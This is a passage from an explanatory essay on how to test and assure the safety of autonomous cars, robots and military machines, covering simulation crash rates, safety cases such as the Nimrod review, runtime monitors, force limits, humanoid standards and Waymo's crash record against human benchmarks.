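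In the traffic test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps over 936 hours, using several cloud computers. Liu and colleagues estimate that it crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The laps also revealed failures that nobody had staged. When another car edged into a small roundabout at one position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. The team reported the fault and Autoware's developers fixed it. A tester with a list of roundabout cases could easily have missed it, because the failure did not occur when the other car was in a slightly different position.

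A crash in Sun and colleagues' simulations illustrates why a car needs both tests. Another car cut in sharply, and Autoware braked to a stop, then pulled away so slowly that the driver behind ran into it. The staged cut-in test involves only two cars and ends once they can no longer collide, so it cannot produce this kind of crash. In the 2026 results, Autoware passed that test without a collision, although it overreacted to the other car in about four out of five cases.

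The trial was an easier test for the statistical method than for the software. A system that crashes about once every 330 miles would crash 100 times in roughly 33,000 miles of plain simulation, so testers could measure its crash rate without importance sampling. The method is needed for cars that crash about as rarely as human drivers do, and the Autoware result provides little evidence of its accuracy for those cars.

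The researchers also took two real cars to the Mcity track to see whether the tests would work there. A Tesla running version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software faced a dummy car and a dummy child, each on a low platform that a car can safely drive over. It passed all ten cases. A car that failed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6 percent chance of passing ten in a row.

### Two crash rates for one system

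Earlier in 2025, Sun and colleagues from the same team reported 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware Universe, 38 percent more than the 3.01 figure, based on about 6,000 runs. Both studies used a simulated Mcity, reported 936 hours of computing and supplied the software with perfect information about its surroundings. A revised traffic model, a different version of Autoware or chance could explain the gap, but the published descriptions do not give enough information to determine the cause. The 2026 paper does not add a third measurement, since its crash rate, number of laps and computing time are the same as in the 2025 report by Liu and colleagues.

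The comparison with human drivers changed even more, from about 2,000 times the human rate to about 1,000 times, mostly because Sun and colleagues used a human benchmark of 1.86 crashes per million miles and the later papers used 3.00.

If a car is meant to be 20 percent safer than a human driver, a 38 percent difference between two estimates, or a 61 percent difference between two benchmarks, could decide whether it passes. These differences matter little for Autoware, which is far too dangerous for public roads on either estimate.

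### Testing military machines

Armed forces have to prepare for a wider range of conditions than carmakers do, and have less data about them. The Department of Defense recommends alternating between large batches of cheap simulations and small numbers of accurate live tests. Simulations can cover a huge number of situations only because they simplify them, and the most realistic trials are too slow and expensive to cover many.

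Suppose testers are evaluating software that helps an armed ground vehicle distinguish a rifle from a shovel. They first test the camera and recognition software alone, on a million simulated scenes at different distances and light levels. The software is nearly always right within 200 metres in daylight, and nearly always wrong beyond 500 metres at dusk. Live tests in those conditions would add little, so the testers look for the distances where performance changes quickly, perhaps between 300 and 350 metres, and send people with real shovels onto a test range at those distances.

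If the live results match the simulation, the testers add another component, such as the software that decides whether to fire, and begin again. If the results differ, they look for the error in the simulation, fix it and rerun the large batch. They continue until they are testing the whole machine in realistic conditions.

Some tests mix real and simulated elements, which the department calls live, virtual and constructive testing. A real vehicle moves around a range while people in simulators control some of the other participants and a computer generates the rest. The Michigan team did something similar, installing Autoware in a Lincoln and driving the car around an empty track among computer-generated vehicles, so that the test used real brakes and steering without putting anybody in the car's way. In one run the Lincoln had a green light and "collided" with a simulated car that had run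 a red one.

A boundary search can show in which situations a weapon makes mistakes, but not how often it will make them in use. To estimate that, testers would need the military equivalent of p(x), the probability of each situation, such as a farmer carrying a shovel 320 metres from the vehicle at dusk. Car researchers can estimate such probabilities from recorded traffic and crash reports.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) doubt that military testers can do the same. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, they conclude that statistical sampling "will not work" for complex autonomous systems, because the relevant probabilities are likely to be unknown even without an adversary. If so, the Michigan method cannot produce a trustworthy failure rate for most autonomous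 weapons, however good the simulator. Testers could still report a separate error rate for each set of conditions. A commander could combine those rates with an estimate of how often each set will occur, but the result would be unreliable if that estimate were wrong.

### Recording how the machine reached its decision

Sparrow and colleagues recommend examining the machine's internal workings, because outward behaviour rarely shows which step of a decision went wrong. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. They wrote before the investigation was finished and could not tell whether the software had mistaken her for something like a plastic bag, wrongly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or identified the danger and left the braking to the safety driver.

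To tell such explanations apart, testers have to record the sensor data, how the machine's internal model of the world changed and which action the software selected. They also need to know what a correct internal model would look like. That can be difficult, because the model may not resemble a human description of the scene and may lack information the machine needs. For instance, a car might brake badly on ice because its model cannot represent temperature.

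A diagnosis also helps testers judge whether more development would solve the problem. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a radar that detects targets by their motion. If it misses fast-moving targets, engineers can probably fix it. A more sensitive setting catches more slow-moving targets but also raises more false alarms. A stationary target may look exactly like an object in the background, and then no adjustment will help. A weapon that relied on such a sensor to avoid people would need another safeguard for anyone standing still.

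Autoware illustrates the difference between finding a failure and explaining it. On some laps it stopped in the middle of a junction although its light was green. Testers could see this from outside, but the cause was in the software. The part that predicts other vehicles' movements did not account for traffic lights, so Autoware was waiting for a car that was facing a red light.

The Department of Defense calls this kind of recording cognitive instrumentation. It acknowledges that few tools for it exist, that the recordings can produce more data than testers can handle, and that some AI components may remain hard to understand even with a complete record.

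### Certifying one task at a time

The department also suggests that testers approve a machine for individual tasks, much as people earn qualifications in stages. Testers might first approve an autonomous vehicle to carry supplies along a known road, and only later to patrol a town. They would withhold approval for any task without enough evidence to support it. The department accepts that designing realistic tests for each task takes a lot of work, and that judging complex decisions is somewhat subjective.

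Task-by-task approval partly answers the objection about unknown probabilities. Testers can find out who uses one supply road, and how often, much more easily than they can describe every place an army might send a vehicle. But a certificate limits only what commanders may ask the machine to do. If the rifle-recognition software is approved for daylight use within 200 metres, its users can obey that limit and still encounter a child with a toy gun, a case that no test included.

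Even the US Department of Defense's testers do not expect tests alone to show that an autonomous machine is safe. Sparrow and colleagues point to explosives, which the US military accepts after analysts put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million, or sometimes one in 10 million. Testing could not establish such low probabilities, so the analysts also rely on other evidence. For autonomous machines, the department likewise advises testers to combine the results of every method into one argument for safety. It would accept weaker test evidence for a machine with a validated monitor that can override unsafe decisions.

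## The view that tests must be backed by a safety argument and physical limits

Many safety engineers would not trust even a large, well-designed test campaign on its own, because nobody can test every situation an autonomous machine will meet. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told a trade magazine that there is "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety" (James, 2026, *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*). On this view, the maker must also explain why the machine is safe, in enough detail for a critic to find the weak points, and build it so that many of its mistakes do no serious harm.

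Koopman also rejects a single average as the measure of success. According to *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025), he and the legal scholar William Widen define safety as meeting a set of constraints rather than minimising total risk. A robotaxi fleet might kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do and still hit more children outside schools. If one of the constraints limits harm to children, that fleet is unsafe even though it saves lives on motorways.

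### A safety case about pedestrians

The author of a safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Industries took up the method after disasters such as the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, writes Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. A small part of a safety case for a driverless car might look like this:

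| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight, on streets with a 25 mph limit, the car is acceptably unlikely to injure a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. |
| Argument | The car passes parked vehicles slowly, detects a pedestrian as soon as part of the body is visible, and then brakes hard enough to avoid a serious injury. |
| Evidence | Records of the car's speed beside parked vehicles, the detector's score on labelled street images, and braking runs on a track with a child-sized dummy. |
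| Doubt | The detector's score is an average over all pedestrians, and the detector may do much worse when a vehicle hides half the body. |

The doubt weakens the link between the evidence and the claim without proving the claim false. Hawkins calls this undercutting. A record of the car failing to detect half-hidden pedestrians would instead be a rebuttal, because it would contradict the argument directly.

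An average score can hide how often a detector fails in difficult conditions. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, ran a small pedestrian detector on 1,000 street images. His software flagged images that seemed to show a difficult condition, such as a distant pedestrian or one close to a vehicle. In a random sample of 200 images, 34 percent were flagged and contained a pedestrian the detector missed. The figure was 98.5 percent for the 200 images with the highest risk scores. About 37 percent of all the images were flagged, so the random result implies that the detector missed somebody in nearly every flagged image.

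Commercial cars use better detectors, but their makers' evidence can have the same gaps. Only two of Hüger's 1,000 images showed night scenes, so a good score on the whole collection would have given almost no evidence about driving in the dark. He recommends reporting such gaps next to the score.

The car's developers could address the doubt by testing the detector on more half-hidden people, or by recording late detections once the car is in service. They could also make the car drive more slowly past parked vehicles, which would reduce the harm even if the detector is poor. Driving more slowly is an example of a design change that results from a safety case.

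If a safety case's conclusion depends on 20 claims and an assessor is 99 percent sure of each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20 percent. The Department of Defense lists the difficulty of calculating overall confidence as a limitation of the method. Conservative Bayesian inference, described earlier, can combine confidence from a safety case with a road-test record, but someone still has to put a number on the confidence from the safety case.

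The usual definition ties a safety case to a given operating environment, but Koopman (2025) points out in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* that autonomous vehicles work in changing environments that nobody has completely defined. His examples include unexpected obstacles and unexpected types of vehicle.

### What UL 4600 and ISO 21448 require

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, and Koopman was a principal contributor to it. It requires a safety case for the whole system and, according to its issuer, Underwriters Laboratories, prescribes the topics that the case must address. The 281-page first edition came out in April 2020. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that it covers the quality of the safety argument and does not prescribe a test.

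The standard has no pass mark, does not cover road testing and does not define an acceptable level of risk. A company could in principle present a thorough, well-organised case for a level of risk that the public would reject.

ISO 21448 deals with a narrower problem, which engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the standard covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate. For example, the camera may work while the software fails to treat a person lying in the road as a pedestrian. A fault such as a broken camera cable falls under an older standard, ISO 26262.

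Developers who follow ISO 21448 have to define what counts as covering the operating conditions, and then measure how much their tests cover, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026). This forces them to look for gaps like the missing night scenes in Hüger's images. But they can measure coverage only against a written description of the world. If that description leaves out people who fall over, the tests can reach full coverage without including anyone who falls.

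### The Nimrod safety case

Companies may write safety cases to justify decisions they have already made. In the best-known example, leaking fuel caught fire on a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

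His executive summary, which a training company has republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the work failed. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. One of these hazards was the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. The ministry's project team later rated it "tolerable". People on the project assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

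In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. He still called safety cases invaluable, but wanted them to be shorter, written with the people who operate and maintain the machine, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the machine was safe.

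Defenders of safety cases usually reply that an independent assessor should check them. Independence was not enough on the Nimrod project, where staff at the independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, did not look for mistakes and approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but its standard of independence is weak. According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor may work for the developer and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts from the development team make the detailed technical assessment, and the company does not have to show the case to anyone outside. Haddon-Cave complained that auditors of military safety cases examined the process instead of the substance. An assessor who checks only that every claim has a document attached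 could make the same mistake with a driverless car.

After the Nimrod Review, Britain created an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Remembering Nimrod XV230* (2026). Hawkins would also bring in outside reviewers several times during development, while design changes are still affordable, and have the developers record their own doubts as they write.

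These are sensible responses to the failures Haddon-Cave found, but researchers have little evidence of how much they help. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins were still asking which research methods could measure whether safety cases work.

### A monitor that can take over

Engineers can also build limits into the machine, so that safety depends less on an argument about its main software. One way to do this is runtime assurance. The main controller, which may use machine learning, chooses an action, and a much simpler monitor predicts whether that action would take the machine outside its safe limits. If it would, a switch gives control to a fallback, such as a program that brakes the machine to a halt.

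The Department of Defense calls this arrangement a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy, meaning that it always responds the same way to the same inputs. The monitor works with any main controller that connects to it properly, so engineers do not have to understand everything the main controller might do. They may also be able to check a small monitor by formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design obeys a stated rule in every possible state. The department warns that such proofs can become very expensive for large systems.

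Defining the safe limits is difficult, and so is finding a fallback that is always safe. A warehouse robot can usually stop safely, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger, and a drone that stops its rotors falls on whatever is below.

A monitor for an autonomous weapon needs little more than a position and a clock to call off an attack outside a permitted area or after a permitted time. To enforce a rule against attacking civilians, it must be able to recognise them, which people do not trust the main controller to do.

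### How early a robot has to brake

A monitor for a mobile robot can use a separation distance, which is the smallest gap at which the robot can start to brake and still stop before it reaches a person. Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 metres per second towards someone who is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. The gap has to allow for the following distances:

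- The robot travels 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 metres before the brakes act.
- It travels another 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.56 metres while braking.
- Braking takes 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 seconds, so the person walks for 1.05 seconds in all and covers 1.6 × 1.05 = 1.68 metres.

The total is about 2.7 metres. In general,

S = vT + v²/(2a) + u(T + v/a) + E

where v is the robot's speed, u the person's speed, T the reaction time, a the braking rate and E an allowance for sensor error. If the sensor may overestimate the gap by 10 centimetres, the robot has to start braking at 2.8 metres. If it travels at only 0.5 metres per second, the distance before sensor error falls to about 1.1 metres.

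If its assumptions are true, this result is much stronger than a test record. It holds for every warehouse layout and every decision of the main controller, and it doesn't require running 30,000 encounters. But it can fail if any assumption is false. If the person is running at 3 metres per second and the robot starts to brake at 2.7 metres, the robot will still be moving at about 0.9 metres per second when they collide. A wet floor that reduces braking would also make 2.7 metres too short.

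The guarantee fails if the sensors do not detect the person. The monitor compares 2.7 metres with the distance to the nearest person it has detected. If a worker is crouching behind a pallet and the sensors miss him, the monitor has no distance to compare and never applies the brakes. Unless the main controller happens to stop or turn the robot, it hits him at its full 1.5 metres per second, even though the calculation is correct.

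Late detection is nearly as bad. If someone steps out 1 metre away and walks towards the robot, the robot will still be moving at more than 1.4 metres per second when it hits them.

The monitor's value therefore depends on whether it misses the same people as the main controller. If both use the same camera, they may fail together, and the monitor then adds no protection. Butler and Finelli identified this weakness in backup programs.

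Designers can reduce the overlap by giving the monitor a different kind of sensor. A laser scanner, for instance, measures the distance to any solid object in its view without having to recognise it as a person. It cannot see through a pallet either, so the robot also has to slow down wherever somebody could be hidden.

### Making contact harmless

Limits on force can protect a person even if every sensor fails to detect them. Industrial robot arms that share a workspace with people often rely on these limits. An earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, set limits on force and pressure for contact between the arms and people. According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*, it is now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, the half of the main industrial robot standard that covers installation and use.

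A simple model shows what designers can change. If the contact behaves like a spring, the peak force is

F = v√(mk)

where v is the speed of impact, m the effective mass of the two colliding bodies and k the stiffness of the contact. With an effective mass of 4 kilograms, a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and a speed of 0.5 metres per second, the peak force is 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object. At 1.5 metres per second it is 300 newtons. Padding that reduces the stiffness to a quarter halves the force.

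Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI* describes a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger because he had not moved his hand away before its turn. A robot with low enough limits on its grip force and speed could have made the same mistake without injuring him.

Force limits also make testing easier. If no contact the robot can make will injure anyone, testers do not need to know how often it fails to notice people. They can measure the force of the worst contacts, which takes far fewer trials than estimating how often a rare failure happens.

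Physical limits work only for some machines and tasks. An arm that is harmless with a soft gripper can cut someone if it holds a knife. The 2025 standard uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "cobot" because an arm's safety depends on what it is doing. A car cannot meet such a limit at any useful speed, and neither can a drone that carries explosives.

Force limits do not prevent harmful decisions either. *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* argues that current work stops robots from bumping into people, which it calls a solved problem, but does not safeguard the underlying AI model's decisions. A kitchen robot could stay within its force limits while handing a toddler a bottle of drain cleaner. Preventing that requires tests of the robot's language and vision models. The objection is fair, but it is too early to call physical contact a solved problem, especially for robots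 that walk on two legs.

### Robots that fall when the power fails

An emergency stop makes many industrial robots safe by cutting power to their motors. A humanoid robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power may make it fall on someone nearby.

A fall can be much more dangerous than a collision. If a 60-kilogram humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules. That is about seven times the robot's kinetic energy when walking at 1.5 metres per second, although only part of it would go into a person underneath. Falls also affect the separation distance. A 1.7-metre robot can fall onto someone more than a metre away without taking a step, so it needs clear space around it even when it has stopped.

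A safer fallback would be to kneel or sit down before switching off. To do this, the robot needs a charged battery, working motors and software that can still keep its balance. The fallback therefore depends on much of the same complex machinery whose failure it is meant to handle, and engineers can't check it as easily as a brake. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that researchers are working on control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls, but that work to adapt the main safety standards is lagging.

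Existing standards leave a gap for mobile balancing robots on industrial sites. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, does not apply to industrial sites.

The planned ISO 25785-1 would fill the gap for factories and warehouses. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, so its requirements could still change. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), which would mean publication in 2028. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027.

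ISO 25785-1, which is unfinished, will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. For robots elsewhere, ISO refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on proposals for mandatory national standards, including standards for the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids. It also reports that humanoids are spreading quickly into elder care and childcare, where the person next to a falling robot may be unable to get out of the way.

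## The view that only staged use in the field can settle it

Simulations and safety cases can leave out events nobody thought of, such as a pedestrian falling over. Real streets contain those events at their true frequency. Advocates of staged use would therefore put a few machines to work, count the harm they do, and add more only if the count stays low.

They also argue that delaying deployment leads to more deaths. Nearly 40,000 people die in American traffic accidents each year, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). If driverless cars did 1 percent of the country's driving and killed 20 percent fewer people per mile, they would prevent about 80 deaths a year, so a five-year delay would mean about 400 more deaths. Waymo's safety data page cites a RAND modelling study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years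 for much safer ones.

This argument assumes that the cars are already safer, which is still in doubt. If they were 20 percent more dangerous, early release would cause 80 more deaths a year. The first small fleets also drive too little to save many people, so their main value is the information they provide.

### How fast a fleet can grow

Expanding use in stages limits the damage if the machine turns out to be dangerous. By the zero-failure formula, if a machine has gone n miles without a harmful failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per mile. At that rate, it would cause about 3m/n harmful failures over the next m miles. Doubling the total distance would therefore cause about three, and a stage ten times as long as all previous stages combined would cause about 30. An operator who watches closely can stop before that many occur, especially if minor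 crashes give an early warning.

Waymo began with safety drivers behind the wheel. It opened a public robotaxi service in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that Waymo's cars drove 70,000 miles without a human driver in San Francisco in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024, more than 190 times as many. Steps that large are cautious only if the earlier miles in Phoenix are good evidence of how safely the cars will drive in San Francisco.

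Waymo introduces new vehicles in a similar way. In October 2026 it announced that a new version of its Ojai robotaxi would start in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas before expanding to other cities (Waymo, 2026).

Field use reveals faults that earlier tests missed, but sometimes only after the fleet is already large. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo issued the recall after several of its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

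### Waymo's criteria for release

Waymo decides whether new software is safe enough before releasing it. It bases that decision on a safety case and pass marks for the car's equipment, driving behaviour and operations, not on its crash record. The stated goal is an "absence of unreasonable risk". Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, treat the results of driverless service as one part of a longer cycle of safety assessment. A good record in the field gives the company more confidence in the process that approved the software.

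One pass mark compares the car with a model of a human driver in staged emergencies. Waymo calls the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". The modelled driver is sober and already looking at the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the driver's response time follows a straight line:

response time = b + k × ramp-up time

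The ramp-up time is roughly how long the danger takes to become obvious, and Waymo's researchers fitted the line to the reactions of real drivers. Lowering b makes the modelled driver react faster, which makes the test harder for the car. Waymo uses a lower b for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with other vehicles, so the test is stricter when they are at risk, but Waymo decides how strict it is.

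### The record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company compares the number of crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect average human drivers to be in over the same distance in the same places.

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
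|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts in the first two rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard calculation for rare events that treats the human rate as exactly known, so they account for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for errors in the benchmark.

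Even with that reservation, the difference between seven pedestrian crashes and the 93 that human drivers would have had is large. If the benchmark were double what it should be, the reduction would still be about 85 percent.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark starts with police crash records and official mileage for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver usually adds only one to Waymo's. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

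Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers in a city have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one elsewhere, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.75. If the robotaxis do 80 percent of their driving downtown, the adjusted benchmark is 3.4.

Finally, the company raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that American drivers do not report to the police. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction from 82 to 74 percent. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so its results look slightly worse if human drivers leave some of those crashes unreported too.

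Different choices can produce very different benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Teoh and colleagues included the whole urban area, gave no extra weight to dense districts and made no adjustment for unreported crashes. But they left out Waymo's most trivial incidents, which lowered the company's rate. They estimate a reduction of 76 percent in San Francisco, while Waymo estimates 90 percent.

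### Independent analyses

Quartz reports calls for more independent evaluation because Waymo or its partners produced much of the evidence. The IIHS study is the most direct answer so far. To compare driverless cars with human drivers, Teoh and colleagues read reports of 736 incidents from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. The resulting crash rates, given earlier, run to the end of 2024. The rate for Waymo's driverless cars was 68 percent lower than for human drivers overall, 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the cars had driven little, it was 3 percent higher.

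The study provides almost no independent confirmation for pedestrians. Its one pedestrian crash gives a rate 76 percent below the human rate, with an interval from 97 percent lower to 69 percent higher. Its three cyclist crashes give a rate 19 percent above the human rate, with an even wider interval. An independent team could learn much more by repeating the work on the 271 million miles.

Even independent researchers depend on the company for mileage and crash descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify crash reports from all operators and found a sign that a report's wording affects how it is classified. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party. The model, working from the operators' descriptions, classified only seven that way. People reading the same descriptions may make similar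 mistakes.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. About half of the driverless cars in the crashes that Jang and the IIHS team studied had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42 percent of the difference in how often crashes of automated and human-driven cars cause injury. Empty cars cannot explain the pedestrian results, because an empty car can hit a pedestrian just as hard as an occupied one. Airbag deployments are also 82 percent lower, and they do not depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo.

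Critics quoted by Quartz object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Using human crashes from the same areas makes the comparison fairer but does not show how the cars would perform on other roads. None of the cities has much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways. Results differ even between the cities where Waymo operates. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a study of how insurers should price driverless cars, calculates how much weight a city's own crash record should get relative to the average of all the cities. For Waymo's four cities, the weight on the city's own record was only 12 to 46 percent, because the individual records were still thin.

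Another dispute is about which human drivers to compare the cars with. The average includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. In a study of insurance claims, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo also compared Waymo's cars with people driving recent models, a somewhat harder test. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92 percent fewer than all drivers. But people who drive newer cars are not necessarily careful, and Waymo had only two injury claims.

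### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's test requires, but the test also requires that no one be killed in those miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and says it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in them.

In the IIHS data, human drivers on comparable streets were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six in 271 million miles. Waymo has confirmed three crashes that caused serious injury or worse, so at most three were fatal. If no more than one was fatal, the record is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, because a fleet with the human rate would have one or none less than 2 percent of the time. If all three were fatal, the evidence is weak, because such a fleet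 would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. The count may also rise, since Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report.

Pedestrian deaths make up only some of the six, so the record is even weaker evidence about them. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Those results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own model of the crashes.

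### Judging one collision

By Waymo's criteria, the Santa Monica collision should be one of the seven pedestrian crashes in the table. Waymo compared it with the NIEON model, in which the driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph instead of under 6 mph, with more than five times the energy.

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman accepts that such models are useful but objects, as described earlier, that they start with the emergency. He wants a comparison with a careful and competent driver, who would have adjusted to the double-parked cars and children. He told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

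A rough calculation supports him. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by a fixed amount over a given distance. Braking from 17 mph to under 6 reduced the square by at least 17² − 6², or 253. A car that was the same distance away when the girl appeared, and braked equally hard, would therefore have stopped before reaching her if it had been going slower than √253, or about 16 mph. The zone that ended 40 feet earlier had a limit of 15 mph, which would have been slow enough.

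*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a study of Waymo's cars, also distinguishes avoiding a conflict from responding well to one, and uses NIEON to measure the response. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a successor to NIEON, developed with the Dutch university TU Delft, and described it as a model of a "careful, competent" driver. The company still presents it as a benchmark for avoiding collisions, so it may not resolve Koopman's objection about speed. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would show what the child was doing before she emerged.

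In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of US state highway safety offices, said the cars should be judged on data from millions of miles rather than on single incidents. He is right about the failure rate, since one more pedestrian crash hardly changes the comparison with 93. But a good average can hide poor behaviour near schools, as in Koopman's example of the robotaxi fleet. The cars' behaviour there is already in question for another reason. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations.

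### Learning from combat

Armies can also learn from use, and in war they revise weapons quickly. Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones, and manufacturers on both sides keep changing radios, navigation and targeting software to overcome the jamming. A drone held back for a year of full testing might be useless by the time it passed.

The US government has shown similar urgency. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that President Trump directed the armed forces in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, comparing cheap drones to the longbows with which an outnumbered English army beat the French at Agincourt. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating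 by October 1, 2027. Its mission includes building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and adapting them continually. The argument resembles the one for robotaxis, except that delay mainly endangers the lives of a country's own soldiers.

Militaries can measure some things very well in combat. A unit that launches 1,000 drones and loses 400 to jamming knows its loss rate to within about three percentage points. If a software change halves the losses, the next few hundred launches will show it. Cameras often record hits too.

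Harm to civilians is much harder to measure. Suppose a weapon that looks for soldiers makes 1,000 fatal strikes and kills 950 soldiers and 50 farmers. Reviewers see the same blurred images that misled the software, and mistake 40 of the farmers for soldiers. They therefore report 990 successful hits instead of 950, and an error rate of 1 percent instead of 5. Even a correct count of dead farmers would not give the failure rate per encounter, because nobody records how many farmers the weapon detected and left alone.

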